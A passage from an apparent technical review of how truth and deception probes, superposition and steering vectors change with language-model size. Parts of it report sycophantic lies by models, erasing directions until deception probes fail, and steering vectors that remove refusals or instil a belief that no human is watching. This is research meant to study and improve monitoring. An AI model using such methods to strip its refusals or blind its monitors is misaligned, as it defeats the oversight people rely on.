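The general direction is at least as clear in a much larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it on Qwen3-32B and got an AUROC of 1.0 among both affirmed and negated statements. The facts and the model generation both differ from Vicidomini's, so the small gap between 0.954 and 1.0 is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

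The number comparisons fit the same explanation. After training on "larger than" statements, Garg's wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probe scored 7% at 13B, barely better than this classifier, which uses only the words. At 70B the probe scored 55%, which suggests that the general and reversing features are about equally strong at that size.

### One general feature or two narrow ones

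The four points about Paris would have the same coordinates if the model instead had one feature for the truth of affirmed statements, pointing along (1, 2), and another for the truth of negated statements, pointing along (1, −2), with each feature zero for the other kind of statement. A probe along (4, 0) would still work, but it would be adding up two narrow features, and the model would have no general truth feature.

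A reader of the forum summary raised a similar objection, asking whether the general direction was an elementary feature or a combination of features that might not occur together in new data, such as French text. Bürger replied that it could be a combination. The evidence against this was that the direction, learned from simple statements on a few topics, also worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

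The problem gets worse with more domains. Suppose a model has ten perpendicular directions, each tracking truth in one domain and inactive in the other nine. Their sum classifies all ten domains perfectly. Joint training will find that sum, so success on the training domains is weak evidence of an abstraction, much weaker than success on a domain left out of training.

Results on how well truth probes generalize are mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024) found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred better to new tasks than probes trained on a single dataset. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, 2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie but poor transfer to longer conversations.

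### Statements the model has to work out

Most truth probes use facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues added statements that take several steps to check. They tested chat versions of Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest of the six factual tasks uses statements that place one city in one country. Others use negations of such statements, combinations of two of them, or counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Three arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations.

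In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the simplest facts worked well on negations and conjunctions at layer 25, but not on counting over five cities. Training a probe on lists of two cities didn't help. It scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Its score dropped as soon as the lists reached three cities. With two cities, the model may be able to check each one without counting.

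Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on single operations such as 37 + 15 = 52 did much worse on equations with two operations and even worse on equations with three, and one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But the single-operation probe averaged 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. That transfer is evidence against the idea, mentioned in a comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, that some models represent "accurate factual recall" instead of truth. The correctness of a sum becomes readable in later layers than the correctness of a simple fact, which suggests that the model computes it.

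Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could correctly judge the harder statements when asked. If Llama-3.1-8B often miscounts, its activations may not contain reliable information about whether those statements are true for a probe to detect. The harder statements are also longer. The boundary they found could therefore reflect the model's ability rather than its concept of truth.

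The answer also depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Vicidomini chose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B because affirmed statements were easiest to read there, and the general feature might be the stronger one a few layers later.

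Adding instructions to the prompt had a surprisingly large effect. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the statements alone. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved, and the two-operation probe now averaged 0.96. Opening the prompt with a meaningless sentence, "Green table running bright", moved the directions less and did not bring the same improvement.

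### Lies that please the user

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of truths, mainly on the chat model Llama-3.3-70B. Their five basic types were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the other four.

Probes trained on the basic types, by contrast, were close to guessing on sycophantic lies, at about 0.55. The researchers first asked the model science questions on their own, then asked them again with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular option. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie, and compared these cases with ones where the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

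They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on that dataset scored about 0.28 on the basic types, so it tended to mistake true statements for false ones and vice versa.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, almost matching the probe trained on that dataset alone. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They propose that models hold truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

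They found examples along the whole range by erasing directions one after another. Five mutually perpendicular directions each worked well across all the domains. After they removed these shared directions, others remained that worked in a single domain and were near chance elsewhere. When they erased everything that predicted one type of truth, probes for the other types still worked on their own data but stopped transferring to some of the other types, so there are also directions that only a few domains share.

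The joint probe is open to the objection about sums, since its training data included sycophancy. The steering results also support that objection. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Most of the domain-specific directions raised this difference, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.05 and 0.93. Ying and colleagues say the general direction may be a blend of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones may affect what the model writes.

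Their study also gives a reason to distrust low cosines between probes. The ordinary cosine treats all coordinates equally, including thousands along which activations barely vary. They replaced it with

(**u**ᵀ**Σv**) / √((**u**ᵀ**Σu**)(**v**ᵀ**Σv**)),

where **u** and **v** are the probe directions and **Σ** is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same examples. Take the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10), and let the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98.

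In the truth data, the corrected measure explained 98% of the differences in transfer between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The directions for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near zero, yet a probe trained on one scored 0.99 on the other. Some of the near-perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues report may therefore be more similar in practice than their angles suggest.

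### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for cones of truth directions with the gradient method that Wollschläger and colleagues had used for refusal. They asked chat models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then sampled directions from each cone, erased them from the activations, and counted how many correct answers became wrong:

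| Model | One direction | 2D cone | 3D cone | 4D cone | 5D cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |

A single direction flips nearly every answer even in the smallest models. The 2B and 3B models cannot hold several such directions, or at least the search did not find them. Qwen2.5-3B does better with four dimensions than with two. Every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones, so the search evidently missed better two-dimensional cones.

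Yu and colleagues also report that true and false statements separate less clearly in plots of the smaller models' activations, and suggest that an abstract representation of truth may emerge more clearly with scale. In their discussion of limitations, they give the range of model sizes as 1.5B to 7B, but they report results for models from 2B to 14B.

The directions may represent agreement with the user rather than truth. The search favored vectors that turned "No" into "Yes" on false statements when added, and "Yes" into "No" on true ones when erased. An agreement direction would do both. When free to choose their words, the steered models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions control more than one English word, but this fits agreement as well as it fits truth. Asking the models whether each statement is *false* would help to distinguish the two, because the correct answer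 for a true statement would then be "No".

### How far these studies vary size

Most of these studies use extra model sizes to check that a result holds in other models, not to measure how it changes with size. The three models that Bürger and colleagues name come from different releases and differ in size by less than a factor of two. Poulis and colleagues test one pair from the same release, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and the failure on counting appears in both. Yu and colleagues test two sizes of Gemma and three of Qwen.

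Ying and colleagues made the widest comparison, measuring how well probes transferred from four of the basic truth types to sycophancy in base and chat versions of Llama at 8B and 70B. In the base models, the AUROC was 0.74 at both sizes. In the chat models, it was 0.59 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B. A ninefold increase in parameters made almost no difference, though transfer should have improved if the larger model had a more unified concept of truth. Post-training lowered the score by at least 0.12 at both sizes. Two Qwen2.5 models showed the same drop from base to chat, but only when the researchers regularized the probes more strongly.

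The result from Qwen2.5-1.5B conflicts with the strong form of the abstraction claim, that small models have no truth direction that survives negation. A weaker form is still plausible, in which the general direction becomes more prominent relative to the narrower ones as models grow. That would explain why Bao and colleagues' probes worked on negated statements for more topics in stronger models. The trend is not steady, however, since Marks and Tegmark's transfer from statements about cities to their negations was worse at 70B than at 13B.

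A proper test would use a model family with many sizes, such as Qwen2.5, and only facts that its smallest model answers correctly. Researchers would present each fact in all four forms and measure the strength of the general and polarity-dependent directions separately at every layer. If the general direction had an onset, it would be indistinguishable from noise below some size, rather than gradually overtaking the polarity-dependent direction.

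## What extra width changes in the network and in the probe

Qwen2.5-0.5B has a width of 896 and Qwen2.5-72B a width of 8,192, so comparing the two models also means comparing activations with different numbers of dimensions. Extra width could make a concept linearly decodable only in the larger model in two ways. The network has more dimensions, so it may be able to keep the concept separate from everything else it represents. The probe also has more weights, which might let it fit the labels even if the network represents the concept no better.

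### Three features in two dimensions

A network can give perpendicular directions to only as many features as it has coordinates. *Superposition* means storing more features than that by letting their directions overlap. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes superposition as a form of compression whose drawback is *interference*, where the presence of one feature disturbs the reading of another.

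The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is either off or on, and when it is on it adds its direction to the activation. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading for that feature:

| Features on | Activation | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
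|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is on, the interference is negative, so a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero recovers all three features perfectly. If A and B are on together, each halves the other's reading. If all three are on, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were on.

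Overlapping the three features gives less error than dropping one if they rarely coincide. If each is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the squared errors of the three readings after the nonlinear step add up to an average of 0.00015 per input. Giving A and B perpendicular directions and dropping C produces an error of 1 whenever C is on, or 0.01 on average, about 66 times as much. If each feature is on half the time, the average error is 0.56 with overlap and 0.50 with C dropped, so dropping C is slightly better.

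### Why rare features lose out

Real features differ in frequency, and a network loses little by leaving out a rare one. Without the nonlinear step, the best two-dimensional compression of three independent features keeps the two that vary most and drops the third. The nonlinear step lets rare features share directions with little error, because they seldom occur together. According to Gurnee and colleagues, earlier experiments on toy networks found that the most common and important features get separate dimensions, with increasing overlap among the rest.

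A third dimension would let A, B and C be perpendicular, which would remove the interference. In a language model, extra width could free a direction for a concept that the smaller model had dropped, which would be a true onset. It could also make an existing direction easier to read, because random directions overlap less in a wider network. The typical cosine between two of them is about 1 divided by the square root of the width, or 0.033 at a width of 896 and 0.011 at 8,192. Suppose 1,000 other features of equal strength are on at once, in random directions. The AUROC for reading a concept along its own direction then rises smoothly, from about 0.75 at a width of 896 to 0.91 at 3,584 and 0.98 at 8,192, without the network gaining a new concept.

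Limited width may also lead a network to form general features. Saurez and colleagues point out that a model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its activations have coordinates, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. They argue that the best arrangement builds these directions from shared features, such as a France direction common to "Paris" and "Marseille". If they are right, a shortage of width favours reusable features, but their argument doesn't predict which ones a small network will have room for.

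### Features that appear, split or stay the same

Gurnee and colleagues looked for these effects in seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They probed *neurons*, the units inside a feed-forward step. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. The probes covered more than 100 features, including the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word, the occupation of a named person, and compounds such as "social security".

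Each probe could use at most *k* neurons. If a probe does well with one neuron, that neuron tracks the feature closely, but if it needs many, the feature is spread across them. Such a small probe has little capacity to memorize accidental patterns. This makes comparisons across widths fairer, although a larger model still offers more neurons to choose from.

Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but individual features differed widely. Some gained dedicated neurons only in larger models, while others split into finer features. Many did not change, or appeared at some sizes and not others with no obvious pattern. Early layers represented many word combinations with overlapping sets of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code.

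Splitting can make a concept look harder to read in a larger model. Suppose a small model has one neuron that is active on exactly the French words, while a larger model has one neuron for French nouns and another for all other French words, each covering half of the French words. Gurnee and colleagues score probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged words that are French) and recall (the share of French words that are flagged). The small model's neuron scores 1. Each of the larger model's neurons has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A probe that adds the two neurons' activations scores 1, as would an ordinary linear probe.

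### How tangled are the neurons?

The idea that extra width makes room for concepts is most plausible if concepts are badly tangled together in small networks. In 2023 many people thought this was true of networks in general, and Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Several studies from 2026 contradict this view.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They replaced the activations of all other neurons with averages and checked whether the model still ranked the correct verb form above the wrong one. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which is about as few units as a sparse autoencoder needs. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the feed-forward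 step, which mix the neurons' contributions together, and produced circuits about 100 times as large. Some of the apparent complexity therefore came from measuring those outputs instead of individual neurons.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes further, though it presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons broadly understandable at every size. Smaller networks had coarser concepts, not mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, they had a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

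If small language models work in the same way, a probe for deception might fail on one because the model groups deception with related things like fiction or persuasion. The probe's mistakes would show whether this is the reason, because interference from unrelated features should cause false alarms on all sorts of text, while a coarse concept should cause them mainly on fiction and persuasion. Cammarata's car example also conflicts with the usual account of how models represent truth, in which the small model has the narrow features and the large one has the general concept.

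*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, but some had several. The 92.2% figure excludes a block of neurons that is always active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that when this block is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%.

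A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs without having unrelated effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

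Almost all of this evidence on language models comes from models with at least eight billion parameters. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for Gemma-2-2B, and Cammarata studied a wide range of sizes, but only in image models. These findings therefore provide little evidence about language models small enough to fail the tests for truth or deception.

### More neurons at work in larger models

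A pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai, written in reply to Cammarata, compares 23 language models from 270M to 35B parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the average trend in Pythia. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it must keep about 286,000, compared with 14,000 in the smallest.

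A rough calculation shows why this matters for superposition. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and a width of 640, and the largest has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. Per layer, the smallest model has about 1.2 needed neurons for each coordinate and the largest has 0.9, so the largest is slightly less crowded. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, and summed over all layers, the count is about 22 per coordinate in the smallest model and 53 in the largest. These counts don't measure interference directly, because neurons are not the same as features and later layers may overwrite earlier ones. Still, a wider model doesn't necessarily have more spare room, because it also does more at once.

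Even if every neuron had exactly one job, there would still be interference in the residual stream, which most probes read. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer and a width of 4,096, so the vectors that a single layer's neurons add to the residual stream must overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) similarly argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through the low-dimensional residual stream, which forces the connections between them into superposition.

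Single neurons also cannot yet replace probes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they did better than keyword search.

### More coordinates, more ways to fit

The worry about the probe goes back to a counting result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions, in *general position*, which rules out special alignments (in two dimensions, no three points may lie on one line). There are 2^*N* ways to divide them into two labelled classes. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

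2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)].

For four points in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the diagonal labelling from the start of the report and its reverse. When there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives all 2^*N* labellings, so a hyperplane can separate the points under any labelling. Because the probe's threshold is adjustable, this also holds when there is one more point than there are dimensions.

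With 1,000 examples at a width of 3,584, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the network represents the concept.

Even in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has a width of 896, a hyperplane can separate 1,000 points under almost every labelling. The share of labellings it can separate falls to one half at 1,794 points. Marks and Tegmark's two sets of number comparisons contain 3,960 statements in total. LLaMA-2-7B has a width of 4,096, so a probe on it could already fit any labelling of those statements, and the extra coordinates at 13B add nothing to the probe's ability to fit them.

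A probe that has memorized labels assigned by coin flip is right half the time on new examples, whatever its width. Extra coordinates that contain only noise make a probe worse on new data. Suppose the averages of two classes are two standard deviations apart along one direction, and the activations have independent noise of equal size in every coordinate. With 500 examples per class, a difference-in-means probe has an expected AUROC of about 0.85 on new data at a width of 896 and 0.75 at 3,584. With unlimited labels, it would reach 0.92 at both widths. If the signal stayed the same as models grew wider, probes trained on the same number of labels would therefore score lower on the wider models.

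Wu and Wei found something similar with two probes on a single model, Qwen2.5-32B. The last-token probe detected truth better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe, which has many times as many weights, did better with more. The all-layer probe also reads every token, so the number of weights is not the only difference, but the crossover would be expected if extra weights need extra labels before they help.

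Testing on held-out examples does not remove every advantage that width gives a probe. If opposite corners of a square share a label, no line separates the two classes, but a plane can once a third coordinate holds the product of the first two. A wide layer with random weights and a nonlinearity has many features that roughly approximate such products. A probe could combine them and succeed on new examples even if the network had learned nothing about the concept.

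### Controls that separate the two effects

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has merely memorized labels, and testing it on other datasets shows whether it relies on quirks of a single dataset. Probing an untrained network of the same width shows how much random features contribute to the probe's accuracy.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to test whether a probe can succeed by memorizing its inputs. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well on new sentences only by learning which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Suppose the real score rises from 0.80 on a small model to 0.92 on a large one, while the control score rises from 0.60 to 0.85. Selectivity then falls from 0.20 to 0.07, which suggests that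 the larger model mainly made individual words easier to identify. Shuffling the labels across all occurrences is a weaker check, because no probe can predict those labels on new data.

Researchers can also project every model's activations down to the same number of coordinates, but this may put the wider model at a disadvantage. A random projection from 3,584 coordinates to 896 keeps about half the length of any direction. In the noise example above, that halves the distance between the classes, and the best possible AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. Keeping the 896 directions with the most variance avoids this problem if the concept varies a lot, but it may entirely discard one that varies little. Comparing networks that already have the same width is cleaner.

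If a nonlinear probe succeeds on the small model where a linear one fails, the small model may encode the information nonlinearly. But a nonlinear probe can memorize more, so it needs its own control task. Extra probe weights are less of a problem for interventions, because a direction that fits the labels does not necessarily change the model's behavior. Interventions still need a comparison with random directions of the same length.

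The main studies ran these controls, among others:

| Study | Models | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, truth | LLaMA-2, 7B to 70B | Transfer; interventions at 13B and 70B |
| Bao and colleagues, negated facts | Llama, 7B to 70B | Transfer; a nonlinear probe; an untrained copy of the 8B model |
| Wu and Wei, safety tasks | Five families, 0.5B to 72B | Separate test set; nonlinear probes on 13 models |
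| Li and Kim, grammar | Five families, 14M to 14B | Transfer; shuffled labels |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha, names and tasks | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Names and tasks reshuffled in every trial; interventions at 1.4B and 6.9B |
| Li and colleagues, Othello | One network | An untrained network; nonlinear probes; interventions |
| Karvonen, chess | 25M and 50M | Equal width; untrained networks; interventions at both sizes |
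| Arditi and colleagues, refusal | 13 chat models, 1.8B to 72B | Interventions on every model |

Several of these controls cover only models on which the probe worked. A claim that a concept becomes linearly decodable at a certain size is also a claim about smaller models, where a nonlinear probe or an intervention would be more informative.

The narrowest of Ravfogel and colleagues' toy networks never came to separate true from false texts, while wider ones did. This shows that extra width alone can change a network so that a concept becomes linearly decodable. Karvonen's chess networks show that a concept can also become easier to decode without extra width.

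Qwen2.5 also allows an equal-width comparison, because its 14B and 32B models both have a width of 5,120. In Wu and Wei's measurements, the all-layer probe for truth needed more labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the 32B model than on the 14B model, even though the 32B model has more than twice as many parameters. This is consistent with an explanation based on width, but the label counts in this family are so irregular that a single pair is at most weak evidence.

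## What follows for probes and steering methods developed on small models

A team that builds a probe on a 1B model has to retrain it for a 70B model, because the two models' activations differ in length. Equal length would not be enough to make the probe transfer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.497, about chance, for safety probes copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The team can keep its labelled data and its decisions about whether the method works, which layer to read, how many directions to look for and which kind of probe to train. However, any of these decisions can be right for the small model and wrong for the large one.

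### Rejecting a method too early

The team might drop a method because its probe scores poorly on the small model. Suppose it needs an AUROC of 0.90. These are the numbers of labels that Wu and Wei's all-layer probe needed to reach that score on four of the Qwen2.5 models, where a dash means that a million labels were not enough:

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 560,000 | 7,100 | 920 | 120 |
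| Sycophancy | – | 130,000 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | – | – | – | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | – | – | – | 20,000 |

A team that probed for truth only in models up to 7B would never reach the score it needs, although 2,900 labels are enough at 72B. The larger model can even require less computation. Wu and Wei multiply parameters by labels, which roughly tracks the computation needed to run the training examples through the model. By that measure, reaching 0.90 on harmful requests takes about 20% less computation on the 72B model than on the 1.5B model, and this doesn't include the price of the extra labels the smaller model needs.

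Results from a partly trained large model can mislead in the same way as results from a small one. On OLMo-3 7B, the error of a last-token probe for truth fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model.

### Accepting a probe that reads the wording

A high score on the small model can be just as misleading. On the 14 public safety datasets where a classifier using only words did well, probes on Qwen2.5-7B all ended with an AUROC of about 0.90 or more, so a good score there is weak evidence of what the probe detects. Wu and Wei discarded another dataset because all its examples followed one template and more than half of the test data had leaked from the training data.

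*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends running a text-only classifier alongside every probe, including on at least one dataset the probe was not trained on. The paper's own probes clearly outperformed the text-only classifier on XSTest, but their advantage was much weaker on OR-Bench. Both datasets test how a model handles harmless requests that sound harmful, the kind of request on which these probes fail.

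A probe score that improves with model size doesn't guarantee that the probe has found the intended concept, because larger models may also compute a narrower feature more clearly. Marks and Tegmark's results suggest this, because their probes trained on statements about cities did worse on negated statements at 70B than at 13B.

### Keeping the same layer

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, truth is easiest to read at layer 16 of 24, while in the 72B model the best layer is the 64th of 80. Keeping the same relative depth works better than reusing layer 16, but it gives about layer 53, which is still too early. For evaluation awareness, even relative depth is unreliable, because Manek found the best layer near the output in some sizes of Qwen2.5 and near the input in others.

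Always probing the last layer would exaggerate the benefit of size, because it raises the error on truth by 0.084 at 0.5B but only 0.018 at 72B. Testing every layer at each size avoids this, as long as the team chooses the layer using examples that it leaves out of the final score.

### Assuming one direction where there are several

Erasing one direction may remove most of what a probe can read in a small model but leave much of it in a large one. Boxo and colleagues had to erase far more directions at 14B than at 3B before probes could no longer detect deception. In the larger Qwen2.5 models, refusal cones with more dimensions also kept working. A team removing a concept from a larger model should therefore train a new probe after each erasure rather than assume that the number of directions it found at 1B is still enough.

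A monitor that relies on one direction may miss some cases. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, and these probes performed close to chance on lies told to please the user, even in a 70B model.

### Choosing a probe whose ranking changes

The best probe depends on both the size of the model and the number of labels. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads only the last token with one that learns how to weight the last 64 tokens. The learned weights began to outperform the last-token probe at about 3,200 labels on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,000 on the 7B model and 316 on the 32B model. A team that tested both probes on the 1.5B model with 1,000 labels would therefore reject the learned weights, even though they work better at 32B. Similarly, mass-mean probes do worse than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B but roughly match it on the larger models.

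The team could avoid this mistake by training every kind of probe on the large model. They could also use Wu and Wei's laws to predict the ranking from smaller models, which takes less compute.

### Forecasting the next size

Wu and Wei tested their laws by fitting them to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicting the error for the next size up. Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have enough sizes for this. Across six tasks and two kinds of probe, this gave 72 predictions of the error for probes trained with the most labels. Of these, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three models, and 10 of 12 when it used six.

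A miss of 0.02 can be large relative to the error being predicted, which is only 0.056 for truth at 72B. Neighbouring sizes also tend to have similar errors, so guessing that the next model will do as well as the last one is fairly safe. Wu and Wei therefore counted how often a prediction was within 25% of the measured error. Predictions from the size law were this close in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the "no change" guess, so the law is useful, but less so than the 97% figure might suggest.

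Forecasts are worse when labels are scarce. Over whole learning curves, from 32 to a million labels, only 47% of 702 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured value.

Longer extrapolations were surprisingly accurate. Wu and Wei fitted the law to only Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, then predicted the errors of the four larger models. At 72B, 24 times the size of the largest model in the fit, the predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 2 of 11 when assuming no change from 3B. Over whole learning curves, though, only 39% of the predictions for 32B and 72B were that close. These longer extrapolations were all within one model family.

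The laws can also predict when one kind of probe overtakes another. Wu and Wei used the five smaller models to predict probe errors for truth on Qwen2.5-32B. With a million labels, the predicted error was 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe. The all-layer probe should therefore have the lower error with enough labels, but it needs more labels to approach its best score. Putting these errors into the label laws, with the constants for the whole family, gives roughly 0.23 for the all-layer probe and 0.14 for the last-token probe at 1,000 labels. At 100,000 labels, the values are 0.07 and 0.08, so the curves must cross in between. Wu and Wei predicted a crossing at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

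The laws worked unusually well in that case. In 200 random combinations of task, model and label count, using them to choose a probe gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. Always using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above that did so 68% of the time. When using the laws led to the worse probe, its error was on average 0.006 higher than the better probe's.

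Wu and Wei also used the laws to decide whether to collect more labels or move to the next model size. In 45 cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, they chose the cheaper one 33 times using the laws. The best simple rule, which is to move to a larger model once the learning curve has flattened, led to the cheaper option 26 times.

The choice of model can be right even when the predictions behind it are inaccurate. In one example, the laws predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 on truth would take 14,900 labels with the 7B model and 7,230 with the 14B model, which made the 14B model slightly cheaper. The 14B model was cheaper by more than predicted, because the 7B model needed about 16,000 labels just to reach 0.15.

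### Where the forecasts stop

Each new model family needs its own fitted constants. At 8B parameters, the all-layer probe for truth gets halfway to its best score with about 140 labels on Qwen3.5 and about 1,200 on Qwen2.5, so constants fitted on one family could be wrong by a factor of more than eight on another.

The fit should also use models with the same kind of training as the target. Laws fitted to the base Qwen2.5 models overestimated the error of the chat versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the smaller chat models, all four predictions of the next size were within 0.02.

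Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so either the total or the active count could be used to predict probe error. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about three billion at a time. The law for the last-token probe predicts an error of 0.028 from the total and 0.089 from the active count. The measured error was 0.044, so the total gives the closer prediction here, but it is too low.

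None of these tests covers data unlike the training set. A team could predict the ordinary test score at 70B almost exactly and still not know whether the probe works on negated statements or long conversations.

### Translating a steering vector

A steering vector from a small model also has the wrong length for a large one, but researchers can translate it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, ran the same text through two models and fitted an affine map that predicts one model's activation from the other's:

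**h**_large ≈ *M***h**_small + **p**

The matrix *M* converts an activation of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B into one of 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers fitted it on ten million tokens of general text, with some chat data for the chat models, and used no labels for the behaviours they wanted to steer. They argue that such a map should exist because models trained on similar data learn similar features, and each model's activations are a different linear transformation of those features.

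For a difference-in-means vector **v**, the constant **p** cancels, so the translated vector should be *M***v**. Sadeghi and Becker leave **p** out, but Bello and colleagues' written formula adds it, which would shift every translated vector in the same direction.

Bello and colleagues first tested refusal. They computed a vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and added it at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1 judged whether the replies to harmful requests were harmless. The translated vector removed refusals about as well as one computed in the target model, but the test used only 15 samples at each strength.

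They also translated vectors for 13 behaviours and opinions, including myopia, narcissism and the belief that no human is watching. For each multiple-choice question, they measured how strongly Gemma-2-9B preferred one answer to the other, once with its own vector and once with the translated one. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 for myopia to 0.98 for the belief about not being watched.

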